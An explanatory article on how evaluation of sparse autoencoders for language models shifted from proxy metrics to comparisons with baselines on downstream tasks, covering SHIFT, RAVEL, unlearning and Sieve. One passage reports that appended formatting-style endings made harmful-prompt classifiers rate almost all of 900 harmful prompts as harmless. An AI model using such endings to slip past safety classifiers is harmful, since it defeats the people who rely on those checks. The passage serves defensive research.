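# Who set the new evaluation standards for sparse autoencoder research

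## What sparse autoencoders are and how they were first judged

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers attach to a larger one, usually a language model, to split the larger network's internal activity into parts that people can name. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. By January 2025 SAEs and their close relatives were the field's most popular way of breaking a network into parts without labelled data, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review with authors from nearly twenty institutions. Until late 2024 researchers judged an SAE mainly by how faithfully it rebuilt the network's activity and how few parts it needed. By 2026 they increasingly asked whether it beat simpler methods at a useful task.

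### Activations and the trouble with neurons

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer of the model produces a long list of numbers called activations. In Pythia-410M, a small open model, the list has 1,024 numbers. Anyone who has the model's weights can record these numbers, but interpreting them is harder. Some neurons (positions in the list) each stand for one thing, but many don't. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

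The usual explanation is superposition. A space with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. If only a few concepts are present in any one piece of text, a network can represent each concept as its own direction, a combination of many neurons, with only a little interference. Researchers would then need to look for directions rather than individual neurons, which would only reflect how engineers lay out the network. This remains a hypothesis, and Sharkey and colleagues thought it unclear whether it was fundamentally valid or merely useful.

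Bricken and colleagues tried to build models without superposition, but the models' neurons stayed polysemantic. A model that predicts text can reach a lower loss by letting one neuron cover several concepts vaguely than by having it cover one concept exactly and ignore the rest. So the researchers turned to finding the directions after training.

### How an SAE encodes and rebuilds an activation

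An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x, a list of n numbers, into a much longer list f with one entry for each latent, the name for a single unit of the SAE:

f = σ(Ex + b)

The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

x̂ = Df + c

E and D are matrices of learned weights, and b and c are learned offsets. The function σ sets many entries of f to zero. In the first SAEs it was ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Each column of D is one latent's direction in the activation space. The decoder multiplies each active latent's direction by that latent's strength and adds up the results. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) illustrates the ideal case with an SAE that would split the activation on the token "Canada" into "country", "North America", "starts with C", "noun" and a few others.

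Training adjusts the weights to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second adds up the strengths of the active latents, and λ sets how heavily training penalises them. The two terms conflict because using more latents makes it easier to rebuild x. Later designs control sparsity more directly. OpenAI's TopK version keeps the k strongest latents and zeroes the others. Google DeepMind's JumpReLU version zeroes any latent below a learned threshold and penalises the number of active latents instead of their strength.

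The loss doesn't specify which concepts the SAE should learn. Sparsity serves as a proxy for interpretability, on the assumption that a description with fewer active parts is easier to understand. It is still unclear whether the SAE's units match the concepts that the model itself may represent, so many researchers call the units "latents" and reserve "feature" for those concepts.

These sets of directions, which researchers call dictionaries, can be very large. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations recorded from a layer of 512 neurons.

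### The early metrics

Reconstruction error is the average of that squared distance, also called mean squared error (MSE). Dividing it by the error of always guessing the average activation gives the fraction of variance unexplained, which is easier to interpret. Subtracting that fraction from 100% gives the variance explained. L0 is the average number of latents active per token, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. They reported that each had an L0 below 300 and explained at least 65% of the variance.

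A reconstruction error of a given size may affect the model's predictions a lot or hardly at all. Researchers therefore also splice the reconstruction into the running model in place of the real activation and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. Loss recovered is 0% if the reconstruction does as much damage as replacing the activation with zeros, and 100% if it does none. Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (2024) reports that the language model GPT-2 XL had a loss of 2.88 by itself, 3.06 with the SAE spliced in, and more than 10 with zeros. If we take the last figure as 10, the loss recovered is (10 − 3.06) / (10 − 2.88), or about 97.5%.

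High scores on this scale are easy to get, because it compares the SAE with zeroing a whole layer, which wrecks the model. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) reported that their 16-million-latent SAE for OpenAI's GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss on this scale. Yet GPT-4 with the SAE spliced in predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

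Autointerp was the only early metric intended to assess what latents mean. In the version that OpenAI researchers introduced in 2023, a language model reads passages on which a latent fires and writes a description of the latent. The model then uses only that description to predict how strongly the latent will fire on other passages, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) reports a score of 0.55 for a latent described as "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" and −0.11 for one described as "actions performed by a subject or object". The negative score means that the second description was useless for predicting when the latent would fire.

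Autointerp is known to give high scores to descriptions that are too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which an explanation covering every use of "stop" still scored well. Anthropic's interpretability team later built a harder variant, in which Claude sees two nearly identical sentences, one with a concept and one without, and must say which one makes the latent fire.

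### A worked comparison

Suppose a team has two SAEs for the same layer. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| | SAE A | SAE B |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 40 | 80 |
| Reconstruction error (guessing the average = 100) | 30 | 20 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 80% |
| Model's loss with the SAE spliced in (intact = 3.0, zeros = 11.0) | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Loss recovered | 95% | 97.5% |

SAE A has 40 active latents and an error of 30, while SAE B has 80 active latents and an error of 20, so A is sparser and B is more faithful. Which is better depends on the penalty added to the error for each active latent, and no fact about the language model determines that penalty. With a penalty of 0.1, A totals 30 + 4 = 34 and B totals 20 + 8 = 28, so B is better. With a penalty of 0.5, the totals are 50 and 60, so A is better.

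For this reason, researchers compared designs by training each at many levels of sparsity and plotting L0 against reconstruction error. A new design that reached B's error of 20 with A's 40 latents would be a Pareto improvement over both, meaning it was better on one measure and no worse on the other. Much of the work on new SAE designs in 2024 aimed for this kind of improvement. The table doesn't show whether any of the latents in A or B stands for a concept.

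### Why the field relied on proxies

Checking directly whether an SAE has found the concepts a language model uses would require a list of those concepts, and nobody has one. Bricken and colleagues spent "quite some time" looking for a single number that would show whether an SAE was working. They tried measuring the total information in the SAE and its output, but this did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed. Instead, they read latents by hand, checked how often latents fired, monitored reconstruction error, and experimented with toy models whose true features they had built in.

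The other laboratories had the same problem. Google DeepMind gave the lack of a ground truth as one reason why the science of SAEs was hard to do in language models. Templeton and colleagues had no "gold-standard" measure of quality and called their training loss only a proxy for what they cared about. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) proposed a partial solution, which is to pick a task whose relevant concepts are already known, use labelled data to build a dictionary from those concepts, and compare the SAE with that dictionary. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) argues that true concepts can be recovered in principle, but only if the SAE is about as wide as the real number of concepts and the concepts are at a level of detail that people can verify. The paper does not verify either condition for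 real models.

Proxy metrics can still be informative. Templeton and colleagues found that SAEs with a lower training loss tended to have more interpretable latents, and Gao and colleagues found that lower reconstruction error was associated with less damage to the model's predictions. An SAE that reconstructs activations badly leaves out much of what it should explain, so a gain on these metrics shows that a compact code captures more of the model's activity. Optimising them was reasonable when the alternative was reading latents one at a time.

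Better reconstruction at a given sparsity is much weaker evidence that an SAE has better latents. Gao and colleagues noted that an infinitely wide SAE could give every possible activation its own latent and score perfectly while explaining nothing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed that the measure can also mislead at ordinary sizes. They built artificial data from 50 known features, about 11 of them active at a time, and allowed the SAE only 5 active latents. The trained SAE reached an error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the 50 correct features, held to the same limit, had an error of 4.88.

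This happens because some features tend to occur together. An SAE that can use too few latents at once can reduce its reconstruction error by mixing into each latent a little of the features that usually appear with it, and subtracting a little of those that usually don't. A latent for French poetry might then include a small negative component for Harry Potter. A researcher who relied on the plot of sparsity against reconstruction would choose this muddled SAE over the correct one. With the limit set at 11, the trained SAE found the true features exactly, so the result doesn't count against every SAE. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests on language models suggested that most commonly used SAEs had too low an L0.

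Consistent with this, *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) proved for a simplified setting that forcing every latent to represent a single concept must worsen both sparsity and reconstruction. In another test on synthetic data, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

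Signs of these results had appeared by the summer of 2024. Google DeepMind chose JumpReLU because it was slightly better on the trade-off curve, yet human raters and autointerp scores showed little difference between JumpReLU and two rival designs. Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in its August *Circuits Updates* (2024) that it could not tell whether other groups' gains on the curve were real improvements. To find out, the team built new autointerp tests, then kept those that agreed with the training loss. Tests chosen this way could compare designs, but they were poor evidence of whether the training loss was the right target.

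### Who worked on SAEs, and what Gemma Scope opened up

The first two prominent papers on SAEs for language models came out within weeks of each other in autumn 2023. One was by Cunningham and colleagues, a small group with ties to EleutherAI, a collective for open AI research; Apollo Research, a safety organisation; and MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. The other was by Bricken and colleagues, a large team at Anthropic. The two groups were close, and eight months later Cunningham was a co-author of Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity*.

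In 2024 the big laboratories devoted substantial effort to SAEs. Anthropic made scaling them a major priority of its interpretability team. OpenAI's Superalignment team trained its 16-million-latent SAE on GPT-4. Google DeepMind's interpretability team mainly aimed to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them. University groups at MIT, Northeastern and elsewhere also worked on interpretability, but Claude and GPT-4 were closed, so nobody outside the companies could check or build on SAEs for them. A full set of SAEs for a good open model cost too much for outsiders to train.

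Google DeepMind removed much of the second obstacle in August 2024 by releasing *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a set of SAEs for every layer and sublayer of the open models Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and for some layers of the 27B model. It included more than 400 SAEs, or more than 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity, and over 30 million latents in all. Training them took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3 and about 20 pebibytes of stored activations. The licence let anyone reuse the weights. A student with a modest computing budget could now test SAEs trained by a major laboratory, and a poor result was harder to blame on amateur training.

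Lieberum and colleagues evaluated the suite mostly on the familiar metrics, but warned that there was no consensus on what made a metric reliable. They also included a list of open problems by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Under one heading, Nanda called for SAEs to improve performance on real-world tasks "compared to fair baselines". His suggestions included detecting jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) and comparing SAEs with older ways of controlling a model.

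### Use on a task and comparison with a baseline

Nanda's heading combines two requirements, a downstream task and a baseline, and a study can meet one without the other. A downstream task is one whose goal a person can state without mentioning interpretability, such as detecting harmful requests. (The "downstream loss" in some SAE papers is the spliced-in loss described above, not a measure of such a task.) A baseline is a simpler or standard method applied to the same task for comparison.

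Researchers constantly compare SAEs with two baselines: probes and steering methods that don't use an SAE. A probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to detect a concept in a model's activations. A linear probe does this with a weighted sum and takes very little compute to train. Steering means changing what a model writes by adding to or altering its activations as it runs. The standard method is to record the activations on "Anger" and on "Calm", subtract one from the other, and add the difference to the activations while the model is writing. An SAE can also be used for either task, by training a classifier on its latents or adding a latent's direction to the activations.

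Early papers often compared SAEs with baselines or put them to practical use, but not both. Cunningham and colleagues compared their SAEs with fair baselines (principal component analysis, independent component analysis and random directions), but the comparison was based on autointerp scores. Templeton and colleagues put SAEs to use by turning latents up to change Claude's behaviour in predictable ways, but this doesn't show whether a method requiring fewer resources would have worked as well. Sharkey and colleagues made the same distinction in their review. They described using an interpretation to reach an engineering goal as one test of it, and doing so competitively, against relevant baselines on tasks that aren't cherry-picked, as a higher one.

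The second demand is the more serious challenge, because SAEs take much more compute than probes. It also favours probes, because comparing the two methods on labelled concepts tests what probes do best. A probe can only find a concept that somebody has already labelled, whereas the appeal of an SAE is that it might find concepts nobody was looking for. One of the main disputes became whether this makes the comparison unfair or only shows that SAEs need a different task.

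### Four ways to set a standard

People can set a standard for a research field in four ways, and who gets credit for the new one depends on which of them counts. The easiest is to state the standard, as Nanda did in one line of his list, but no one has to follow a stated standard. The second is to build the test, as *SAEBench* (2025) did, by collecting datasets, writing scoring code and tuning baselines so that other people can run the comparison in an afternoon. The third is to run SAEs against baselines and publish the scores whichever does better, so that researchers writing new SAE papers have to address any unfavorable results. The fourth is to use money or authority to change what the field funds and accepts. For example, a laboratory can move its staff to other projects, a mentor can turn down a fellow's proposal, or a reviewer can send back a paper that reports only L0 and reconstruction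 error.

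## Early demands for useful results and the first task tests, up to 2024

By the time Nanda asked for "fair baselines" in August 2024, researchers had for at least seven years been calling for interpretability methods to be tested on real tasks. In 2017 Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim sorted evaluations of interpretability by how close they come to real use. In the most demanding kind, the intended users, such as doctors making diagnoses, do their actual work with the explanations, and researchers measure whether the work improves. A less demanding kind gives lay people a simplified task. The least demanding kind uses a computed score, such as sparsity, and no human participants. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought such scores most suitable for methods that had already passed a test with people, though they also allowed them for methods that were still immature. L0 and reconstruction error are scores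 of this kind, and SAEs were still immature in 2023.

A year later, Julius Adebayo and colleagues published what became the standard example of a convincing but uninformative explanation. They tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier's decision. For a photograph of a bird, a map might highlight the outline, the eye and the beak, which looks right. But when they replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, some popular techniques still produced maps that looked just as good. A network with random weights has learned nothing about birds, so those maps mostly showed the edges in the image.

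The same worry applies to SAEs. A latent impresses readers when the passages that activate it most all seem to concern one subject, but this doesn't show that the model uses the concept or that finding it helps anyone.

### Casper's ten predictions

Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT, had been making this complaint about mechanistic interpretability for some time. In May 2023 he told the podcast AXRP (2023) that most interpretability research in AI safety aimed at basic understanding, and that engineering applications would better show whether the field was making progress. He wanted a mix of basic research and applications.

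On 5 May 2024, sixteen days before Anthropic released *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Casper made ten predictions about what the company's next SAE paper would do. A page on a prediction-market site, Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, quotes them in full. In shortened form they were:

| | Prediction | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People look at what activates a latent and judge whether it seems coherent | 99% | Yes |
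| 2 | Hand-picked latents, turned up or down, change the model's output | 95% | Yes |
| 3 | A hand-picked demonstration of some useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| 4 | Fine-tuning through the SAE beats standard low-cost fine-tuning | 20% | No |
| 5 | Running the model through its SAE removes unforeseen harmful abilities | 20% | No |
| 6 | Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour present in the SAE's training data | 25% | No |
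| 7 | Finding and fixing a new fault absent from that data | 5% | No |
| 8 | Detecting anomalous inputs without training on examples of them | 15% | No |
| 9 | Adversarial training that perturbs the latents | 10% | No |
| 10 | Arbitrary edits to the model, not chosen by looking at the latents first | 5% | No |

On the day Templeton and colleagues published their paper, Stephen Casper (2024) scored it against this list in *EIS XIII*. For each thing he had predicted with probability p, he gave the paper 1 − p points if it did it and −p points if it did not. The three successes added 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.26 points and the seven misses subtracted 1 point, for a total of −0.74.

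The total is only weak evidence against the paper. It equals the number of items the paper achieved, 3, minus the number Casper expected, 3.74. If we treat the items as independent, this shortfall is within one standard deviation, and the exact pattern of hits and misses was the most likely single outcome, with a probability of about 25%. Casper pointed out that everything he had given more than a 50% chance happened and nothing he had given less than a 50% chance did.

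The misses matter more to Casper's argument. He had written in advance that the first three items had all been done before in the literature, and that none of them would show SAEs to be competitive with other techniques. For most of the remaining seven, he had named something the SAE would need to beat, such as low-cost fine-tuning, data screening or an ordinary autoencoder without the sparsity. The paper made none of those comparisons. Casper wrote that Anthropic had kept to "streetlight demos" and cherry-picked examples "instead of testing applications and beating baselines". In a streetlight demo, researchers look for a success where it is easiest to find, for example by browsing the latents, picking an impressive one and showing that it works.

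He also wondered whether "safety washing" might explain Anthropic's interpretability agenda better than practical safety work did. The scorecard couldn't support that charge about motives. But he didn't think SAE research was misguided.

Some replies to the post defended Anthropic. One commenter noted that its researchers had said openly that interpretability was far from solved, and that the claim to the contrary came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, in letters to the UK Parliament and President Biden. Casper called such points basically fair, but thought that headline claims in Anthropic's papers had fed the misconception. Another commenter argued that it was important to know whether the method worked on a large model at all, and that independent researchers could run the missing experiments but not the scaling experiment. The work was largely divided this way once Gemma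 Scope had given outsiders good SAEs.

Others shared the complaint. One commenter saw the lack of comparisons with other methods, beyond a short passage in the appendix, as a main flaw, and also objected to the lack of benchmarking. Anthropic could have checked, for instance, whether turning sycophancy latents up or down changed the model's score on an existing sycophancy test. The same commenter looked through the passages that activated a latent about dangerous AI and found some highly relevant ones among the weakest activations. Anyone hoping to use the latent as an alarm would therefore have no threshold that separates relevant text from irrelevant text.

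A reader asked Casper whether steering Claude didn't count as a practical task. He answered that a better experiment would have fixed a set of edits in advance, perhaps from an earlier paper on model editing, then tried to make them with the SAE and compared the result with fine-tuning, ordinary steering and other ways of changing a model's behaviour. He admitted that a good comparison would be hard, since an SAE takes a lot of compute before the first edit and very little afterwards, but he didn't accept this as a reason to skip baselines.

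These demands for useful results did not come from a belief that SAEs would lose. In October 2024 the chance of SAEs beating baselines on a downstream task within about a year stood at 63% on a prediction market that Nanda had set up, and Casper thought that too low. He made new predictions about the next SAE paper from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, including a 60% chance that it would report using SAEs to remove a harmful behaviour competitively with fine-tuning and unlearning methods. A member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team objected that "next paper" was a fragile criterion, because the team might next publish any of several other things, including "a paper reporting negative results". The Manifold market on Casper's original list was about whether at least eight of the ten predictions would come true within a year on a model about as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. Its creator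 resolved it to no in June 2025, presuming that they had not.

### Marks's fair fight

Sam Marks, who built SAE methods himself, reached a similar position. In August 2024 he gave a talk at the New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, which he wrote up in 2025. He said that when he read interpretability research, he feared that an insight might be illusory, as with saliency maps, or that it might be true but not matter. To illustrate the second fear, he imagined a researcher discovering that a rounding problem makes GPT-2's internal vector for the phrase "tough luck" 1.00001 times longer than it should be, a finding nobody would ever use.

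People working in a field can find it hard to tell whether its insights are building towards a useful result. Marks drew a comparison with neuroscience, where some people have long hoped to produce a strong truth serum. Neuroscientists have presumably made real progress towards one, but as far as he knew, nothing they had produced worked better than alcohol.

He proposed that more researchers, though not necessarily all, show that their insights let them beat other methods on a downstream task. An illusory insight should fail when someone tries to use it, and a trivial one shouldn't help. Researchers already had sanity checks like the random-weights test, but they tended to invent each one after an illusion had fooled people. A new type of claim could therefore go for a while without a suitable check, whereas a downstream task is available from the start.

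Marks distinguished three settings for testing whether a method beats its competitors. In a "fair fight", the researcher sets a problem with stated constraints, which can be artificial, and every method works within them. In a "no holds barred" test, competitors may also get round the constraints, for example by collecting the data that are supposed to be missing. An "in the wild" test uses a problem that somebody really had. Marks was asking only for fair fights. He thought they gave most of the evidence that an insight was real, while the harder tests also depended on which problems happen to arise in practice. But he wanted the comparison to be with the best baseline that exists, which may not be the best one the researcher knows of. For instance, a new way of making a model more honest would have to beat simply telling the model to be honest.

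One reader objected, citing information theory, which proved useful far outside telephone engineering. The reader argued that its elegance had been the best sign that it would. Marks replied that elegance is a poor reason to expect applications from a framework that has gone a reasonable time without any. He granted that once a framework has enough applications, its elegance is stronger evidence than one more application would be.

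Marks's own example was SHIFT, a technique that *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) had introduced in March. Most of the team worked at Northeastern University, MIT and the Technion. The task was to train a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their professional biographies, when every professor in the training data is a man and every nurse is a woman. A classifier can score perfectly on such data by detecting gender. The usual remedies need at least some biographies of male nurses or female professors, which the task does not allow. The setup is artificial, but similar problems occur in practice. For example, if all the x-rays with pneumonia come from one hospital and all the healthy ones from another, a classifier may learn to recognise the hospital.

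SHIFT starts from a classifier trained on the biased data, which reads the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model with SAEs attached throughout. The next step is to find the latents that most affect the classifier's output. The exact effect of a latent is the change in the output m when its activation a goes to zero:

effect = m(with a = 0) − m(as it is)

Computing this separately for many thousands of latents would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimated it from gradients, which show how fast the output changes as each activation changes. The simplest estimate, the gradient multiplied by −a, covers every latent at once. They used a more accurate version that measures the gradient at ten points on the way from a to zero. A person then reads what the most influential latents respond to and switches off the ones they judge to concern gender rather than profession. The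 classifier can then be retrained on the same biased data with those latents still off.

The team tested the results on biographies balanced by gender and profession. The table's gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups (male and female professors, male and female nurses).

| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
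|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Neurons instead of latents | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

With retraining, SHIFT nearly matched a classifier trained on the balanced data that is withheld in the task. Switching off neurons worked much worse, even though the team chose them using balanced labels, so the SAE did something that the model's own neurons couldn't. The only outside method compared with SHIFT was the concept bottleneck, which classifies a text by how closely it matches a list of chosen concepts. Marks later said it was the only reasonable baseline the team could think of that was allowed under the rules. Casper, who was hard to please, called the problem a toy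 one but thought the paper was "pretty great", because people looking for faults in a real system often don't know in advance what they are looking for.

Marks later learned that a much simpler method was competitive with SHIFT. It deletes the gendered words from the biographies and trains an ordinary classifier on what is left, which obeys the rules and needs no SAE. Deletion might fail on a bias that no particular words give away, but Marks said SHIFT might fail there too. Until somebody found a task where deletion failed and SHIFT succeeded, he would worry that SHIFT was only "fancy token deletion", as some saliency maps had been fancy edge detection. He also conceded that SHIFT would certainly lose a test with no restrictions on method, because a competitor could write some biographies of male nurses.

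This example is awkward for his argument. A careful team picked a task, considered baselines and beat the one it found, but the result still didn't show that the SAE was needed. How much a win on a downstream task shows depends on how thoroughly the team searched for competing methods.

### Comparisons with supervised methods

In early 2024, two groups compared SAEs with methods that are given labelled examples of the relevant concepts. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from a team based mainly at Stanford, came out in February. It tests whether a method can isolate one fact about a thing from other facts about it. Several members of the team later worked on AxBench, a steering benchmark.

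Suppose a method has picked out part of the activation on "Paris" as the part that encodes the city's continent. The tester runs the model on a sentence about Tokyo, copies the value of that part, and pastes it into the activation on "Paris" in the prompt "Paris is in the continent of". If the model now outputs "Asia", the method's Cause score rises. The tester then makes the same swap in the prompt "People in Paris speak". If the model still outputs "French", the method's Iso (isolation) score rises. The final score is the average of the two. Huang and colleagues ran this test on Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, using cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations.

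On entities not seen in training, the SAE scored 48.6%. Pasting in the entire activation scored 40.5%, and principal component analysis, which like the SAE learns its directions without labels, scored 39.5%. An adversarially trained linear probe scored 48.8%, and the best supervised method scored 60.1%. The gap between the SAE and the best method was larger for familiar entities in unfamiliar sentences, where the SAE scored 46.8% and the best method 65.6%.

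Huang and colleagues' own method scored highest, but its training directly optimised both the Cause and the Iso score. Its result shows how much separation is possible in Llama 2, but no unsupervised method could be expected to match it. Principal component analysis is a fairer comparison, and the SAE beat it by 8 or 9 points. The SAE was modest, with 16,384 latents and training data of 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each type of entity. Huang and colleagues also pointed out that it was at a disadvantage because an SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, which adds some error to every swap, while all the other methods can convert an activation and convert it back almost without loss.

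Aleksandar Makelov and Georg Lange, working with Nanda through the MATS fellowship, took a similar approach in May 2024. Their test used a task that researchers already understood unusually well. When GPT-2 Small reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", it predicts "Mary". Earlier research had traced which parts of the model do this and found that three properties of the sentence matter: the name that appears once (Mary), the name that appears twice (John), and which name comes first.

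From these properties the team built a dictionary by hand. The direction for "the single name is Mary" is the average activation over all sentences where that is so, minus the average over all sentences. Each activation is then approximately

overall average + direction for Mary + direction for John + direction for the order

To make the model treat the sentence as if it were about Anna and John, researchers subtract the Mary direction and add the Anna direction. Swaps like this produced the intended prediction more than 80% of the time, except for edits to the repeated name, where doing nothing often gave the right answer. In a blog post, *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task*, the team called such a dictionary a "skyline", meaning a mark of how good an SAE could be on this task.

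The test rules were lenient on the SAEs. A search procedure could choose different latents to add and remove for every sentence, and the latents didn't have to be interpretable to a person. With SAEs trained only on sentences of this type, altering up to six latents could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the single name. SAEs trained on general web text often needed 32 or more altered latents, and the changes sometimes replaced nearly the whole activation instead of editing part of it.

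Makelov and colleagues then added a control in the spirit of Adebayo's test. They trained SAEs on the task's sentences with the decoder directions frozen at their random starting values, so the SAEs could only build activations out of random directions. These SAEs performed much worse than ordinary task-trained SAEs, but about as well as the standard kind, which is trained on web text.

The web-text SAEs contained many latents that matched meaningful properties of the sentences, so they looked fine by the older standard. The team had also warned that it hadn't tuned its SAEs exhaustively. Later in 2024, Makelov tried newer designs in *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task*, using a rule that required little compute to pick good SAEs. These performed on par with the supervised dictionary, and TopK SAEs came closest. Weak SAEs or weak baselines can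 make such comparisons misleading.

The test was also hard to extend because, as *SAGE* (2024) pointed out, a test like this needs extensive knowledge of how the model does the task, which researchers have for very few tasks.

### Comparisons with methods already in use

Later in 2024 researchers began testing SAEs on practical tasks. One was unlearning, or removing dangerous knowledge from a model while leaving the rest intact. In October, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried this on two small Gemma models in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*. Eoin Farrell and Yeu-Tong Lau did the project as MATS fellows, together with Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind, a co-author of *Gemma Scope*.

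The team used 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. Gemma 2B, the older of the two models, got 44% right, but random guessing among four options would get about 25%. To be sure there was knowledge to remove, the team kept only the 172 questions the model answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the options. They looked for latents that fired often on text about hazardous biology and rarely on Wikipedia. Whenever one of these latents fired, they set it to a fixed negative value.

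One latent in Gemma 2B fired on text about natural selection and adaptation. With the latent set to zero, the model still gave more than 99% probability to the right answer on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. Setting it to around −20 made the model equally confident in a wrong answer, without lowering its score on unrelated questions. The SAE could therefore be used to remove a piece of knowledge, but only by pushing the latent far below any value it takes naturally.

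The baseline was Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), an established method that fine-tunes the model's weights to disrupt its activations on dangerous text and preserve them on ordinary text. Farrell and colleagues tried RMU with a range of settings, which made it a strong comparison. On the newer model, Gemma 2 2B, using 10 to 50 latents from *Gemma Scope*, the SAE removed about as much knowledge as RMU. It did more damage to the model's answers on history, geography, computer science and ageing, but disturbed the prediction of ordinary web text less. Farrell and colleagues concluded in the abstract that either SAEs or the ways of intervening with them would have to improve to be comparable with existing methods. *SAEBench* later built metrics from this test and from RAVEL and SHIFT.

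As a control, this team also used the chosen latents to determine when to intervene but pushed the activations in a random direction instead of the latent's own. This worked much worse on Gemma 2 2B, so the directions that the SAE had learned mattered. It worked just as well on Gemma 2B, where the SAE may have only detected biology text, with a large push in almost any direction being enough to spoil the answer. A linear probe could also detect such text, but the team did not compare the SAE with a probe or with ordinary steering, and listed steering as future work. Others kept trying, and *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion.

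In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic trained classifiers on an SAE's latents to recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons, and compared them with the obvious alternative, linear probes trained on the raw activations from the same layer. Casper had said in May that this sort of comparison was missing. The team tuned both kinds of classifier on the same validation data, but the SAEs had some advantage because their training data included extra biology text.

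Bricken and colleagues tested a small research model and Claude 3 Sonnet. On prompts written by a language model, the latents did about as well as the raw activations or slightly better, if the classifier used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. On prompts written by people, the raw activations did slightly better on Claude. The SAE's clearest gain was on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64, a way of writing data as plain characters. The latents scored 0.96 on these prompts and the raw activations 0.90 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). This was evidence that an SAE might help out of distribution (OOD), on data that differ in kind from the training data, and several later studies took up the idea.

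The latents also made it possible to see what the classifier relied on. One that counted strongly towards "harmless" fired on instructions about academic formatting, such as word counts and italics, which happened to go with innocent requests in the synthetic training data. The team wrote three endings of this type, attached each of them to 300 harmful prompts, and found that both classifiers now rated almost all 900 as harmless. As a baseline, they looked for a weakness in the same way using the raw activations and found endings like "Thanks so much for your help!", which worked far less often. The SAE had therefore exposed a fault that the probe shared and that the raw activations didn't reveal. Finding such faults is useful even if the SAE-based classifier is no more accurate, and a table of accuracies would have missed this one.

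The team asked readers to treat the work like preliminary results that a colleague might share at a lab meeting. It called raw activations a strong baseline that may be preferable when performance matters most. A classifier trained only on the residual, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild, did about as well as either of the others, so the residual evidently still held much of the relevant information. The team left this result unexplained.

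Only one of the 2024 tests began with a problem brought by someone outside the field. Benchify, a software company, used language models to write fuzz tests, which feed a program many varied inputs to find bugs. It didn't want these tests to contain regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns, but the models kept including them. Adam Karvonen noticed the problem and worked on it with three people from Tilde Research, a small interpretability company. They published the results in December 2024, stating in the title that SAEs had beaten baselines on a real-world task.

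In the code for Tilde Research's *Sieve*, the SAE method detects latents that fire when the model is writing a regular expression, and shifts the activations away from them when they fire. The team compared this with standard steering vectors and linear probes, and also measured each method's effect on general knowledge. It ran 200 generations per method, on a Gemma model with SAEs from *Gemma Scope* and on Llama models with SAEs that it had trained on code. Tilde Research reported that the SAE methods were better at every trade-off between suppressing regular expressions and preserving the rest of the model's behaviour. Benchify had already tried better prompts and a second model to rewrite the answers. The instructions were so long that strengthening one made the model less likely to follow others.

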